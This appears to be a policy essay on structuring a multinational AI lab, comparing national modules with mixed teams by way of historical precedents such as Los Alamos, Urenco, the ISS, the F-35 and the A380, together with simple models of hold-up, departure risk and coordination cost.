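Fakley, who advised the Ministry of Defence on nuclear science, writes that nobody disputes that Britain benefited considerably from taking part. The Nuclear Museum's *British Nuclear Program* (2017) describes the British bomb as both an offshoot of the American programme and an independent project. That seems right, because the scientists brought home the principles of the weapon, but Britain still had to build reactors, extract the plutonium and learn to work the metal. Britain tested its bomb almost six years after deciding to build one. The Americans had taken about three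 years after the Army took over their project in 1942, with nobody to learn from but far more money and people.

When Britain and the United States resumed cooperation in 1958, their weapons technology had developed along remarkably similar lines, according to Fakley. The similarity may not be due to what the British learned at Los Alamos, because Britain had worked alone for 11 years by then, and two competent teams facing the same physics might have reached similar designs anyway. Britain's 1952 bomb is better evidence of how much the British were helped by what they remembered, though nobody can say how long it would have taken without the wartime work.

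One of the 19 was Klaus Fuchs, who was also spying for the Soviet Union. With the help of his detailed designs, the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb in August 1949, three years before Britain's first test. The Soviet programme had far greater resources than the British one, so the earlier test doesn't prove that documents are worth more than experience. But it does show that a joint lab can lose secrets through a member's staff without that member leaving.

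People in a joint AI lab learn much as they did at Los Alamos, but their countries need different things to use that knowledge afterwards. Britain had to build an industry before it could use what its scientists had learned. A country that already owns a large data centre could start training models within weeks of leaving an AI lab. One without processors would be in Britain's position, and its knowledge of how to train models would quickly become outdated.

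### The French scientists in Montreal

France gained a great deal from the Manhattan Project, though it wasn't a partner. After the German invasion in 1940, several French nuclear scientists escaped to Britain with a stock of heavy water, which some reactors need. Some of them, including Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, later joined a British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal that became part of the project. The chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had stayed in France until 1941, came to the laboratory by way of the United States.

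Kowarski supervised the construction of Canada's first reactor, ZEEP, which started up in September 1945. After returning to France, he managed the construction of that country's first reactor, Zoé, which used heavy water, as ZEEP did, and started up in December 1948. Goldschmidt, who had worked on plutonium chemistry in Canada, went home in 1946. In November 1949, his team extracted France's first few milligrams of plutonium from Zoé's spent fuel. "Rediscovering a secret science lab", in *University Affairs*, quotes the historian Matthieu Lavallée, who says that many of the laboratory's British and French researchers later played important roles in civilian and military programmes at home.

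France's quick achievements were close to the work its scientists had done in Canada. None of them had designed bombs at Los Alamos, and France didn't test one until February 1960, more than ten years after Goldschmidt's plutonium. The delay is a poor measure of the missing knowledge, since for much of that time no French government had ordered a bomb. But the pattern fits the aim of dividing a lab into national modules, which is that people who worked on one stage can rebuild that stage but have to learn the rest.

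The Quebec Agreement barred Britain and the United States from telling third parties about the work without each other's consent, but it couldn't stop staff from other countries from going home. A joint AI lab that hires people from outside its member states should include them in its estimate of what could leak, even though no member's exit will trigger a review of their access.

### A. Q. Khan and the German centrifuge

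Separate national programmes can leak too, as happened at Urenco. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany created the company in the early 1970s to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin fast enough to separate its lighter and heavier forms. Each country had developed its own centrifuge, so the arrangement began as something like a set of national modules, although the countries were working on rival versions of the same machine, not successive stages of one product.

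Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in the Netherlands and Belgium, joined FDO, a Dutch engineering laboratory, in 1972. FDO was a subcontractor for the Dutch side of Urenco, and Khan learned about the Dutch centrifuge through its work. In 1974, India tested its first nuclear device, and Khan offered to help Pakistan build a bomb. A few months later, in late 1974, the Dutch side needed translations of documents on a more advanced German machine, the G-2. Khan could read both German and Dutch and got the job, which included time at the enrichment plant in Almelo.

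Khan left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and information about the companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan set up an enrichment laboratory under him in July 1976. Its first centrifuge followed a Dutch design and its second followed the German G-2. The German design reached Khan because a partner country needed to read it and had passed the work to a contractor. West Germany had never employed him or invited him into its programme.

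A colleague, Frits Veerman, who was a technician and photographer at FDO, grew suspicious of Khan's constant requests for information and saw sensitive documents at Khan's home. Veerman warned his superiors, but they didn't act, and he later lost his job. The Dutch authority for whistleblowers recognised his case only in 2020.

Khan's case shows that *s*, the share of other stages' items that crosses the interfaces, depends on everyone who handles the exchange. In an AI lab, that might include a translator, a company that labels data, or the engineer who converts one country's files into another's format. The lab should log what these people open, and a member should need the owner's permission before it passes another member's material to a contractor. Khan's case can't show how much the Netherlands would have kept if it had left Urenco, because he wasn't a departing member and he took documents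 as well as memories.

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union had captured German and Austrian engineers, including Gernot Zippe, develop a centrifuge. Zippe returned to the West in 1956 and rebuilt the machine from memory in the United States over the next few years. Western centrifuges, including Urenco's, drew on that work. The design that Khan took spread further when his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A former member of an AI lab could similarly pass on a recipe to governments that never signed the lab's agreement and have no duty to keep its secrets.

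## Estimating what stops when a member leaves

When Canada leaves a lab with national modules, the other 400 staff have to continue the work, though none of them has ever built a training dataset. The lab had depended on Canada for data ever since Canada became solely responsible for it.

How soon losing a stage disrupts the lab depends on the stage. If Canada left, the finished model would keep running and Japan could keep training on the last dataset it received. Problems would start with the next model, or with the next fault like the missing tables. If Sweden switched off the processors, training would stop the same day. Norway's departure would probably do the least damage, because the lab could hire outside testers until it had its own again.

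### Kremer's O-ring model

In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal, called an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer borrowed the name in 1993 for a model of production in which one badly done task can ruin the value of all the others. Each task has a quality score from 0 to 1, and output depends on the scores multiplied together. A simplified version for a lab with five stages is:

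output = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅

If all five stages score 0.95, output is 0.77 of what perfect work would produce. If one score drops to 0, output drops to 0 too, however good the other four stages are. With those four still at 0.95, the average score would be 0.76.

Multiplication suits model development fairly well, because a good team at one stage often can't make up for a bad team at another. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, for example, reinforcement learning couldn't teach small models what pretraining had almost left out.

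The lab's normal output counts as 1. When Canada leaves a lab with national modules, the data score falls to 0, and so does output. If the others can keep working with Canada's last dataset at half the usual quality, output is 0.5. In a lab with mixed teams, every stage loses a fifth of its staff when Canada leaves. If each score also fell by a fifth, output would be 0.8⁵, or 0.33, which is less than with the old dataset.

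That is probably too pessimistic about mixed teams. Kremer's scores measure how well people do the work, not how many people do it, and 80 competent engineers can do the work of 100 in 25% more time. If the quality of the work stayed the same, the lab would be slower but its models would be just as good. Whether quality stays the same depends mostly on whether the Canadians knew something that nobody else on their teams knew.

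### What a threat to withhold is worth

Canada may gain more by threatening to withhold its data than by leaving. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Once one party has made an investment that is worth much less without the other, the other can demand better terms. When the members were assigning stages, South Korea could have taken the data stage instead, so Canada couldn't ask for much. Three years later, Japan has designed its pretraining around Canada's datasets, and no other member has a data team.

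Suppose the lab is about to start its main training run, and Canada refuses to deliver the dataset unless the others pay more. If Canada walks out, the other four members will have to spend 150 credits on a new data team and will lose a year, which costs them another 400. Canada will lose the next model, which is worth 250 credits to it. If both sides bargain equally well, they will agree on a payment that gives each the same gain compared with Canada walking out:

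payment = (loss to the others − loss to Canada) ÷ 2

Here the payment is (550 − 250) ÷ 2 = 150 credits, as much as the lab originally agreed the whole data stage was worth. Canada also keeps its access to the model and its chance to make another demand before the next run, both of which a member gives up by leaving.

With mixed teams, the others might lose only 100 credits if Canada left, because work would slow but not stop. The formula then gives a payment of −75 credits. Canada would lose more than the others, so its threat to leave isn't credible, and they might extract concessions from it. A lab with national modules can also weaken the threat. If an encrypted archive of Canada's code and notes reduced the others' loss from 550 credits to 300, the payment would fall to 25.

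The credits are invented, and governments bargain over much more than money. But a choke point can make the lab less efficient even if no member ever uses it, because the others will try to protect themselves. Japan might keep a few data engineers of its own, or avoid fitting its pretraining too closely to Canada's data.

National modules offer some protection against hold-up, because every member has a stage to withhold. Japan could respond to Canada's threat by refusing to start pretraining. Similar mutual dependence may help explain why Russia and the United States kept running the International Space Station together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But national modules protect some members better than others. Threatening to withhold evaluation would give Norway little leverage over Sweden, which has the processors.

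### The chance of losing a stage or an item of knowledge

With the same 3% yearly risk as before, five members have 25 chances to leave over five years, so the probability that at least one of them goes is:

1 − 0.97²⁵ ≈ 53%

With national modules, there is therefore a 53% chance that some stage loses its owner within five years, and with mixed teams the same chance that every stage loses at least a fifth of its staff.

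Losing a fifth of the staff is most serious when the people leaving include everyone who knew something important. Suppose three of the 100 people in a stage know why a training run failed. The lab loses this knowledge only if all three are Canadian. The chance of that is C(20,3) ÷ C(100,3), or 0.7%.

The table sets this risk beside the risk of leakage, on the same assumptions as before.

| People who know the item | Chance that Canada takes it home | Chance that the lab loses it |
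|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 68% | 0.02% |

Telling a second person removes about four-fifths of the risk of losing the item. Telling anyone beyond the third person adds almost no protection but increases leakage.

If each stage has 100 such items and only one person knows each, a lab with mixed teams loses about 100 of its 500 items when Canada leaves. A lab with national modules loses the same number, but all from one stage. If three people know each item, the lab with mixed teams loses three or four. Mixed teams therefore protect a lab from outages only if colleagues share what they know, so strict need-to-know groups can undo much of the benefit.

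### Joint departures and the host state

If members leave independently, there is about a 15% chance that two or more will leave within five years. The real figure is probably higher, since one quarrel could drive out two members. With mixed teams, two departures would leave each stage with 60 people, and the chance of losing an item that three people knew would be 6.1%, nearly nine times as high as after one departure. With national modules, the lab would lose two whole stages.

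The calculation also leaves out seniority and the chance that some Canadians stay on as the lab's employees. Its most serious omission is the host state. If all the processors are in Sweden, both labs lose them when Sweden leaves. The chance that Sweden leaves within five years is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%. Mixed teams can therefore reduce the chance of losing a whole stage from 53% to 14%, but to reduce it further the lab would have to spread its processors over several countries. A host can also cut the power, refuse visas or seize the machines without giving up its membership.

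### The space station's Russian module

Older joint projects give some idea how long it takes to replace a missing part. Russia joined the International Space Station in 1993 and agreed to supply the service module, which would provide the first living quarters, life support and engines to keep the station in orbit. The module was much like a national module, because Russia designed, built and paid for it, and no other partner was making one. Russia then ran short of money, which delayed the launch by more than two years, according to *Space Station* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

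NASA began to worry in late 1995, and by early 1997 it was working on a backup, the Interim Control Module, which could steer the station and keep it in orbit for at least a year, but nobody could live in it. GAO's *Space Station* (1999) puts the cost of the backup and of changes to Zarya, a Russian-built module the United States paid for, at about $261 million. NASA also planned to spend about $730 million on longer-term substitutes, mostly on a permanent American propulsion module.

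In 1998 NASA paid Russia $60 million to continue its work, in return for 4,000 hours of crew time and some storage space, and planned to pay another $100 million in 1999. NASA expected the whole plan to cost about $1.2 billion, and borrowed $110 million from the station's research budget to help pay for it. Russia seems to have been genuinely short of money, so this wasn't strictly hold-up. But the effect was similar, because NASA was paying to help Russia deliver something Russia had already promised.

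Hurrying to replace the module also cost NASA money. It accepted Boeing's design for the propulsion module before settling the technical requirements. Boeing's estimate rose from about $330 million in 1998 to $744 million in April 2000, partly because the first figure left out some of the work. NASA stopped the project that July. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Space Station Propulsion Module* (2001) found that the agency had spent $97 million and 19 months on a design it then rejected. NASA cancelled the next design too, in March 2001.

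The Russian module reached the station on 26 July 2000, and a permanent crew moved in about three months later, according to NASA. Flight International reported that shortly before the launch, NASA had told Congress the interim module would be ready in December if the Russian one failed. After more than three years of work, NASA was still about five months from having a substitute, and it would perform only some of the Russian module's functions.

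In October 2000 NASA put the unfinished backup module into storage, which saved $100 million. According to the Inspector General's report, NASA estimated that it could have the module ready in about 24 months if necessary. The Naval Research Laboratory, which was building it, expected to need longer because it would have to reassemble the team. A joint AI lab's archive of code and notes would similarly become less useful if nobody kept practising with it.

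The American propulsion module would also have been an awkward replacement, because the station's designers hadn't planned for one. The service module occupied the best place for engines, at the back, so the American module would have gone at the front. The whole station would then have had to turn around before it could fire its engines effectively, using about 10% more fuel. An AI lab could create a similar problem by writing training software that runs only on one member's machines.

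### The ExoMars lander

Europe had no replacement ready when it stopped working with Russia on a mission to Mars. A Russian rocket was to launch the European rover Rosalind Franklin, and a Russian-built lander was to set it down. The European Space Agency (ESA) suspended the mission on 17 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine and six months before the planned launch, according to the French space agency's page *Exomars / Rosalind Franklin* (CNES, 2025). ESA's council ended the cooperation in July. In November, ESA's member states agreed to fund a new mission with a European lander (ESA, 2024).

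ESA did not choose Airbus to build the landing platform until March 2025, according to *ExoMars Rosalind Franklin rover will have a European landing platform* (2025). The launch is now due in late 2028, six years behind schedule, and the landing in November 2030. ESA has also had to run a programme to preserve the expertise its science teams built up for the planned 2022 launch. ESA's *ExoMars* page shows that in October 2026 the agency was rehearsing the first drive with the rover's twin on Earth.

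Europe still depends on a partner for the new mission. ESA's *ExoMars Rosalind Franklin (RFM)* lists the launch, the lander's descent engines and the rover's radioactive heating units among NASA's contributions. NASA has approved its part of the project and plans to use a SpaceX rocket, according to Starlust's *NASA approves Europe's first Mars rover mission for Falcon Heavy launch*. But NASA withdrew from ExoMars in 2012 because of its budget, which is why ESA turned to Russia.

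An AI lab would probably face a delay much shorter than six years, because good opportunities to launch to Mars come only about every 26 months and engineers can't correct a lander after it has crashed. It is more relevant that ESA ended the cooperation itself, knowing this would ground its own rover. Members of a joint AI lab might similarly expel the country that runs pretraining and accept that their next model will be late.

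### Turkey's F-35 parts

The United States had more time to prepare before it removed Turkey from the F-35 programme. Turkey planned to buy 100 of the aircraft, and Turkish companies made parts that went into other countries' aircraft too. But Turkey bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system, and the Pentagon feared that operating it near F-35s would expose weaknesses in their stealth.

*F-35 PEO* (Katz and Bertuca, 2019) reported in April 2019 that the programme office expected parts to start running short within three months if Turkey was removed from the F-35 programme. The office also expected 50 to 75 aircraft to be late over two years. In May, the Pentagon asked Congress for permission to move $206 million into finding other suppliers, according to The War Zone's *Pentagon will raid F-35 spare parts budget*. In June, the month before the United States removed Turkey, the Pentagon's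 acquisition chief, Ellen Lord, still said that "None of the steps we are taking are irreversible" (US Department of Defense, 2019).

GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (May 2020) reports that by December 2019 the programme had identified new suppliers for all 1,005 Turkish parts, some of which had come from a single company. About a tenth of the new suppliers had never worked on the F-35, and the main contractor expected establishing the new suppliers to take more than a year. The 2021 edition reports that by December 2020, 17 months after the removal, new sources had qualified for 95% of the airframe parts and 76% of the engine parts.

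The United States kept accepting Turkish parts in the meantime and planned to do so through 2022. This probably did more than anything else to keep production going. The number of aircraft delayed by Turkey's removal is harder to estimate, because parts shortages had already risen from 875 a month to more than 8,000 in the year before.

A joint AI lab would take a risk by continuing to buy data from an expelled member, because a hostile government could hide harmful examples in the data. A new data team would also have no equivalent of the specifications that the new factories followed.

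Estimates of the cost differ widely. In July 2019 Lord spoke of $500 million to $600 million in one-time engineering expenses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD*. GAO's 2021 report gives $108 million for establishing the new suppliers, an estimate made before the programme had negotiated with them. The two figures may cover different work.

Turkey stood to lose far more. The US Department of Defense's *U.S. Begins Process of 'Unwinding' Turkey From F-35 Program* (2019) put Turkey's lost work at more than $9 billion over the life of the programme. By the hold-up formula, Turkey had almost no leverage and the United States had a strong threat, but Turkey still bought the Russian system. The other members of a joint lab shouldn't assume that a government will stay just because it has more to lose than they do.

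### Germany's AWACS crews

NATO's AWACS aircraft are flying radar stations that also direct other aircraft. Their crews mix people from several countries, so they are the closest of these precedents to a mixed team. On 17 March 2011 Germany abstained when the UN Security Council voted to authorise a no-fly zone over Libya. Days later, when NATO began to enforce an arms embargo at sea, Germany withdrew 60 to 70 personnel from AWACS flights over the Mediterranean, according to SAnews' *Germany withdraws from NATO operations* (2011).

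The flights apparently continued without interruption. NATO's *Last Air Mission of Unified Protector concluded* (2011) reports that AWACS commanded all the alliance's aircraft over Libya, which flew more than 26,500 sorties by the end of October. According to an account by Northern Skies Aviation, the detachment in Sicily that spring had about 100 staff, including two full crews and a reserve crew, and worked closely with about 80 British personnel who had brought two aircraft of their own.

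Germany also helped to fill the gap it had made. On 25 March its parliament voted by 407 to 113 to send up to 300 soldiers for AWACS flights over Afghanistan. This freed other NATO crews for Libya, according to Stars and Stripes' *Germany to increase role in Afghanistan, stay out of Libya* (2011). In *Germany shifts AWACS troops from Libya* (2011), the foreign minister, Guido Westerwelle, says the vote showed that Germany was not neutral and did not want to endanger its allies. The article adds that NATO couldn't have operated AWACS over Afghanistan without the Germans. The mixed crews evidently had little spare capacity and might have struggled if Germany had withdrawn from both missions.

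A country that left an AI lab in anger would be unlikely to lend staff to another of the lab's teams. Its researchers would also be harder to replace than aircrew, who train for standard jobs that someone from another country can take over. And Germany didn't use its strongest leverage, the fleet's main base, which is at Geilenkirchen in Germany (NATO, 2011). Mixed crews would have been little help if Germany had closed it.

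### How long recovery took

| Project | What the partners had to replace | Preparation | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | Living quarters, life support and engines | NASA was building a partial backup by 1997 | Original arrived more than two years late; backup was still about five months away |
| ExoMars | Launch and lander | None ready | Six years, if the 2028 launch goes ahead |
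| F-35 | 1,005 parts | Search for suppliers began before the removal | 17 months for most parts, with Turkish deliveries continuing |
| AWACS | 60 to 70 personnel | Crews from other countries could do the same jobs | No known interruption |

The table probably overstates the advantage of mixed teams, because the three slow recoveries involved hardware and the fast one involved people. A lander takes longer to replace than a radar operator however the partners divide the work. Most of an AI lab's work is software and know-how, so the lab should be able to rebuild a data stage faster than ESA can build a lander. Replacing a data centre could take years, though, unless the lab can rent one.

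Preparation also made a large difference. The F-35 programme started looking for replacement suppliers before it removed Turkey, while ESA had to start with a funding decision. A partner that already does similar work helps even more, as ITER found when South Korea took over two of Europe's vacuum vessel sectors.

These recovery times allow a rough estimate of how much research time each design would lose. Each of the five members has a 14% chance of leaving within five years, so on average 0.7 of them leave. Suppose that rebuilding a national module takes 17 months, the time it took to qualify most of the F-35 parts, and that the lab can't train a new model until then. The lab would then lose an average of about 12 months out of 60. The true figure might be lower, because the lab could use old datasets for a while.

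Suppose instead that a lab with mixed teams needs six months to replace the people who left, and works at 80% of its normal speed in the meantime. It loses 1.2 months of work each time a member leaves, and the average loss over five years is less than one month. A lab with national modules could reduce its loss by keeping a tested archive or giving each stage a second owner. If that cut the rebuilding time from 17 months to four, the average loss would fall from 12 months to about three. Both estimates leave out the loss of the processors, which would stop either lab if the host state left.

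## Counting the cost of coordination

A joint lab loses time even in years when no member leaves, because its teams wait for one another and redo work that didn't fit. Five stages make ten possible pairs of teams, and with national modules, every pair that needs to talk must do so across a border, often under a contract that limits what one side may ask the other. With mixed teams, people work across borders within each team, which causes different problems.

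### Where each design spends its time

In the five-member lab, much of the waiting would come from time differences. When it is nine in the morning in Toronto, it is 11 at night in Tokyo. If everyone works from nine to five, six of the ten pairs of countries have no working hours in common in winter. These include the two pairs whose stages depend on each other most: Canada and Japan (data and pretraining), and South Korea and Sweden (post-training and infrastructure). A Japanese engineer who asks Canada a question on Tuesday morning reads the answer on Wednesday, and any follow-up has to wait until Thursday. Giving data and pretraining to Japan and South Korea, which share a time zone, would avoid much of this delay, but negotiators arguing about prestige could easily overlook the problem.

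Mixed teams have far more contact between nationalities. In a team of 100 people, with 20 from each of five member countries, 4,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 81%, are from different countries. But most conversations between them take little effort, because the colleagues share a building, an employer and a set of files.

The hardest part of setting up mixed teams is bringing the staff together in one building. Five governments have to accept each other's security vetting or repeat it. Families have to move, and some good engineers will refuse. The lab needs one set of rules on notice, pensions and tax for people used to five different systems, which is why CERN has its own staff rules. It also needs a working language, almost certainly English, and people who are less fluent may object less often in meetings even when they are right. Mixed teams require most of this effort once for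 each person hired, while national modules require a little effort each time someone has a question for another module.

### Studies of work split between sites

The most useful numbers come from Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment. *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) analysed all 7,201 software changes that two Lucent departments made between July 1997 and July 1999. One department had sites in Britain, Germany and India, the other in the United States and Ireland. Changes that involved people at only one site took about five days on average in the first department and seven in the second. Changes that involved more than one site took 12.7 and 18 days, about two and a half times as long.

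The split changes involved more people, though they weren't larger and didn't affect more parts of the program. Once the researchers allowed for the number of people and a few other factors, the split itself made no significant difference. So dividing work between sites seems to slow it down mainly by drawing in extra people. The study was observational, but both departments showed the same pattern despite having different staff, products and locations.

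A survey of the first department suggests why the extra people were necessary. In a normal week, staff dealt with about 16 colleagues at their own site and five elsewhere, and they found it harder to work out whom to contact at other sites. They reported about two delays a month when they needed something from their own site and about two when they needed something from another, but the local delays lasted 0.9 days on average and the others 2.4 days. They also said that they helped overloaded colleagues at other sites as readily as local ones, but that distant colleagues helped them less. In a joint lab, each government would probably hear this complaint from its own staff and believe it.

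In a case study of a software project split between sites, Herbsleb and Grinter found that fitting the parts together was the hardest step, largely because informal conversation between the sites had broken down. The project had plans, processes and interface specifications, but each failed when something unexpected happened.

Quality may suffer less than speed. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (2009), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues compared components of Microsoft's Windows Vista developed at one site with those developed at several, and found almost no difference in failures after release. But those sites belonged to one company with common tools and schedules. Countries running national modules would have to negotiate these.

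Universities are a closer comparison in that respect, because researchers at different universities have no common employer. In 2005, Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler published a study of 62 research projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good results, while having more academic disciplines did no harm. Meeting in person reduced the problem somewhat. Their 2007 study of 491 projects found that those with more universities did less to coordinate their work, which statistically explained their weaker results.

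All this evidence predates modern remote work. Coordinating across distance still seems to be a problem, even though video calls and shared documents have made it much easier to reach a distant colleague. Longqi Yang and colleagues studied 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States during the first half of 2020. They reported in 2022 that company-wide remote work reduced the share of collaboration time that people spent with other groups by about a quarter. In 2023, Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu compared 20 million scientific papers and 4 million patents from the past half-century or so. Teams spread over several places were less likely to produce breakthroughs than teams in one place, and their members did less of the conceptual work together.

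None of these studies covers the kind of AI agents that now write much of the code at leading labs. An agent could translate a fault report, find the right person to ask, or answer a Japanese engineer's question when it is night in Canada. That would remove some of the delays that Lucent's staff complained about. But if Canada won't let Japan read its cleaning program, it won't let an agent read it for Japan either. Agents therefore reduce the problems caused by distance and language much more than those caused by secrecy, and national modules depend on secrecy at every boundary.

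### Waiting, rework and late training runs

A lab can measure the burden of coordination mostly from records it already keeps. It can log when someone asks another team a question and when a usable answer arrives, then compare waits within a stage with waits between stages. The average can hide a few very long waits, so the lab should also report how long the slowest tenth of answers take. It should count the people involved in each request, since that number was the strongest predictor of delay at Lucent.

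Rework is the share of staff and processor hours spent redoing work that the next team had already accepted. The delay to a training run is the number of days between its planned and actual start, with a cause recorded for each day. A team can make itself look punctual by planning a later start, so the lab should fix the planned date before work begins.

We can roughly compare the two designs by assuming that staff in the invented lab's national modules wait as long for other countries as Lucent's staff did for other sites. With 1.9 such delays a month, each lasting 2.4 days instead of 0.9, they would wait almost three extra days a month. People usually find something else to do while they wait, so we assume that only a quarter of this time is wasted. For 500 staff, that is equivalent to about 18 full-time jobs.

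The main training run matters more. Suppose engineers must fix ten faults one after another before it can start, and four of those faults cross a border. At the first Lucent department's speeds, those four delay the run by 31 days. If the lab has as much computing time as EFAI plans to have, at the same assumed €2 an hour, its processors cost about €550,000 a day whether or not anyone uses them.

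Mixed teams in one building avoid both costs but have others. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, the lab has to hire 100 people. Let a clearance that all five governments accept take three months longer than a national one, and let 80 of the 100 need to move, at €50,000 each. With staff costs of €200,000 per person per year, the totals are:

| Extra cost per year | National modules | Mixed teams |
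|---|---|---|
| Staff waiting for other countries | €3.6 million | – |
| Idle processors before the main run | €17 million | – |
| Longer clearance for new staff | – | €5 million |
| Moving new staff | – | €4 million |
| Total | €20.6 million | €9 million |

Mixed teams cost more in staff time and relocation, and national modules cost more overall only because of the idle processors. If other experiments could fill about two-thirds of the idle time, the two designs would cost the same. Moving the first 400 people would add €20 million to the cost of mixed teams in the opening year. The calculation favours mixed teams in one way by assuming that people from five countries in one building work together as quickly as people from one country, which the Lucent study didn't test.

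It also leaves out the money lost when a late model is out of date, and the cost of rework. Rework is harder to estimate because most handovers cause little of it but an occasional one causes an enormous amount, as happened at Airbus.

### The A380's wiring

The Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft ever built, had something close to national modules. According to The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006), Airbus planned to build nose sections in France, fuselages in Germany, wings in Britain and tails in Spain, then assemble the aircraft in Toulouse, France.

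The countries were supposed to share a three-dimensional digital model of the whole aircraft. But the German and Spanish offices used version 4 of the design program Catia, while the French and British offices used version 5, so engineers in Hamburg couldn't add their electrical wiring changes to the shared model, as Shelley explains in *What can go wrong when you give IT the large*. CNNMoney's *Big plane, big problems* (2007) gives a slightly different account, in which Hamburg at first drew in two dimensions and Toulouse in three. In both accounts, the shared model didn't show the wiring as Hamburg had designed it.

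Each aircraft had 348 miles of wiring in bundles. Mechanics spent weeks threading cables through walls and floors, then found that the wires were too short when they tried to connect one section to the next. By March 2007, another 20 aircraft needed repairs by hand. According to CNNMoney, crews flew assembled planes from Toulouse to Hamburg, where workers tore out and replaced the wiring.

Airbus managers had seen the risk, and Noël Forgeard, then the chief executive, asked engineers in every country to use a single design system. Calleam's *Airbus*, a case study by a consultancy, says that the German designers resisted when the A380's programme manager tried to move them to the French system in 2001, and that nobody settled the matter because of pressure to keep to the schedule. The French company Dassault Systèmes made the software, so choosing it also meant choosing which country's way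 of working would prevail.

By October 2006 the A380 was about two years late, and the Los Angeles Times' *Woes May Have Airbus in a Stall* put the possible loss at $6 billion over four years. AviationPros' *A380's Wiring Fix for Just One Plane, Not Whole Fleet* reports about €5 billion in lost profits for EADS, Airbus's parent company. Airbus had expected to deliver 25 A380s in 2007. It cut the forecast to nine, according to DW's *Airbus A380 Delayed Again*, and delivered one.

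The incompatible software accounts for only part of this. Fehring, an Airbus manager, told FlightGlobal's Kingsley-Jones that tests and customers' requests had led to many more design changes than expected. Airbus was also customising cabins while trying to speed up production. Still, if all the engineers had been able to edit a common model, they would have incorporated many of those changes before anyone cut a cable.

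A joint AI lab could make the same mistake with its training software or experiment logs. Converting a dataset from one format to another is much easier than rewiring an aircraft, and AI agents can do a lot of it. Differences in what the data means are more dangerous. Two countries might both record a "quality score" for each web page but calculate it differently, and the pretraining run would go ahead without an error message.

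### What Airbus changed in 2007

Christian Streiff, who ran Airbus for about three months in 2006, concluded that the company had never properly integrated its four national parts. His successor, Louis Gallois, announced a restructuring plan called Power8 in February 2007. Airbus replaced eight engineering and manufacturing centres organised by country with four transnational ones, each responsible for a part of the aircraft, such as the wing or the fuselage and cabin, wherever the people and factories were. In July, EADS also stopped having two chief executives, one French and one German. New software that would let Toulouse and Hamburg work on the same design was due by the end of 2008.

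The best evidence on whether this helped is the A350, the next airliner Airbus developed. Airbus planned to deliver the first one in mid-2013 but delivered it in December 2014, about 18 months late. That delay was only a little shorter than the A380's. But Boeing's comparable 787, for which partner companies in Japan, Italy and elsewhere made large sections, was more than three years late.

It is hard to say how much the transnational centres contributed to the improvement, if there was one. The common software alone might have prevented a second wiring failure, and people at Airbus had recent, painful memories of the first. Power8 also included 10,000 job cuts, which affected the company in other ways. Airbus kept its factories where they were and changed who managed the engineers more than where they worked, so a joint lab could try the same management change without persuading hundreds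 of people to move.

### The end of the FCAS fighter

The partners in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) spent nine years negotiating and never built an aircraft. French president Emmanuel Macron and German chancellor Angela Merkel launched the €100 billion project in 2017, and Spain joined later. It was to combine a new fighter, a swarm of drones and a "combat cloud", a secure network linking them.

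The partners divided the leadership by component. ECFR's *The trouble with FCAS* explains that the French company Dassault led the fighter, Airbus led the drones and the cloud, and the Spanish company Indra led the sensors. (ECFR is a European think tank, and the article's author was an unpaid member of an Airbus working group on FCAS.) But Airbus also had a large role in the fighter, and the companies never agreed on what leading it meant. Dassault wanted the leader to choose the subcontractors and share little intellectual property. Germany wanted its engineers to learn how to build such an aircraft, which French officials saw as an attempt to acquire French know-how.

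*The FCAS Collapse and Europe's Enduring Coordination Problem* (2026), from Estonia's International Centre for Defence and Security, describes the German side of the same problem. If Dassault kept its knowledge to itself, Germany would depend on a foreign company to repair and maintain its aircraft. Germany feared this dependence and France feared that the knowledge would leak, so any clause that reassured one country alarmed the other.

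They also wanted different aircraft. France needed one that could land on a carrier and deliver nuclear weapons, and Germany needed neither capability. By late 2025, the date for entering service had slipped from 2040 to 2045, and work hadn't started on a demonstrator that was supposed to be ready in 2027.

In June 2026, Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, concluded that they couldn't break the deadlock. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) reports that they gave up the fighter but were looking for a way to continue the other parts, including the combat cloud, under the same name. Two days later, AFP reported that Airbus and seven other companies, most of them German, were forming a group called "Team Gen 6" to build their own fighter (*German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*). German and Spanish companies asked for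 money to preserve what they had developed, because their FCAS contracts were due to end that year (Sprenger, 2026, *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*).

Germany still hasn't chosen a replacement. In October, Britain invited it to join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), a fighter project that Britain runs with Italy and Japan. The head of Airbus said the company could take part, according to Euronews' *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (2026). The alternative is an Airbus-led project for the early 2040s. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, expected a decision by the end of March 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Pistorius* (7 November 2026). He said Germany first had to check whether joining would delay GCAP by more than the partners could accept. This is a sensible worry for any joint project. If a sixth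 member joined the invented AI lab with its own stage, the number of possible pairs would rise from 10 to 15.

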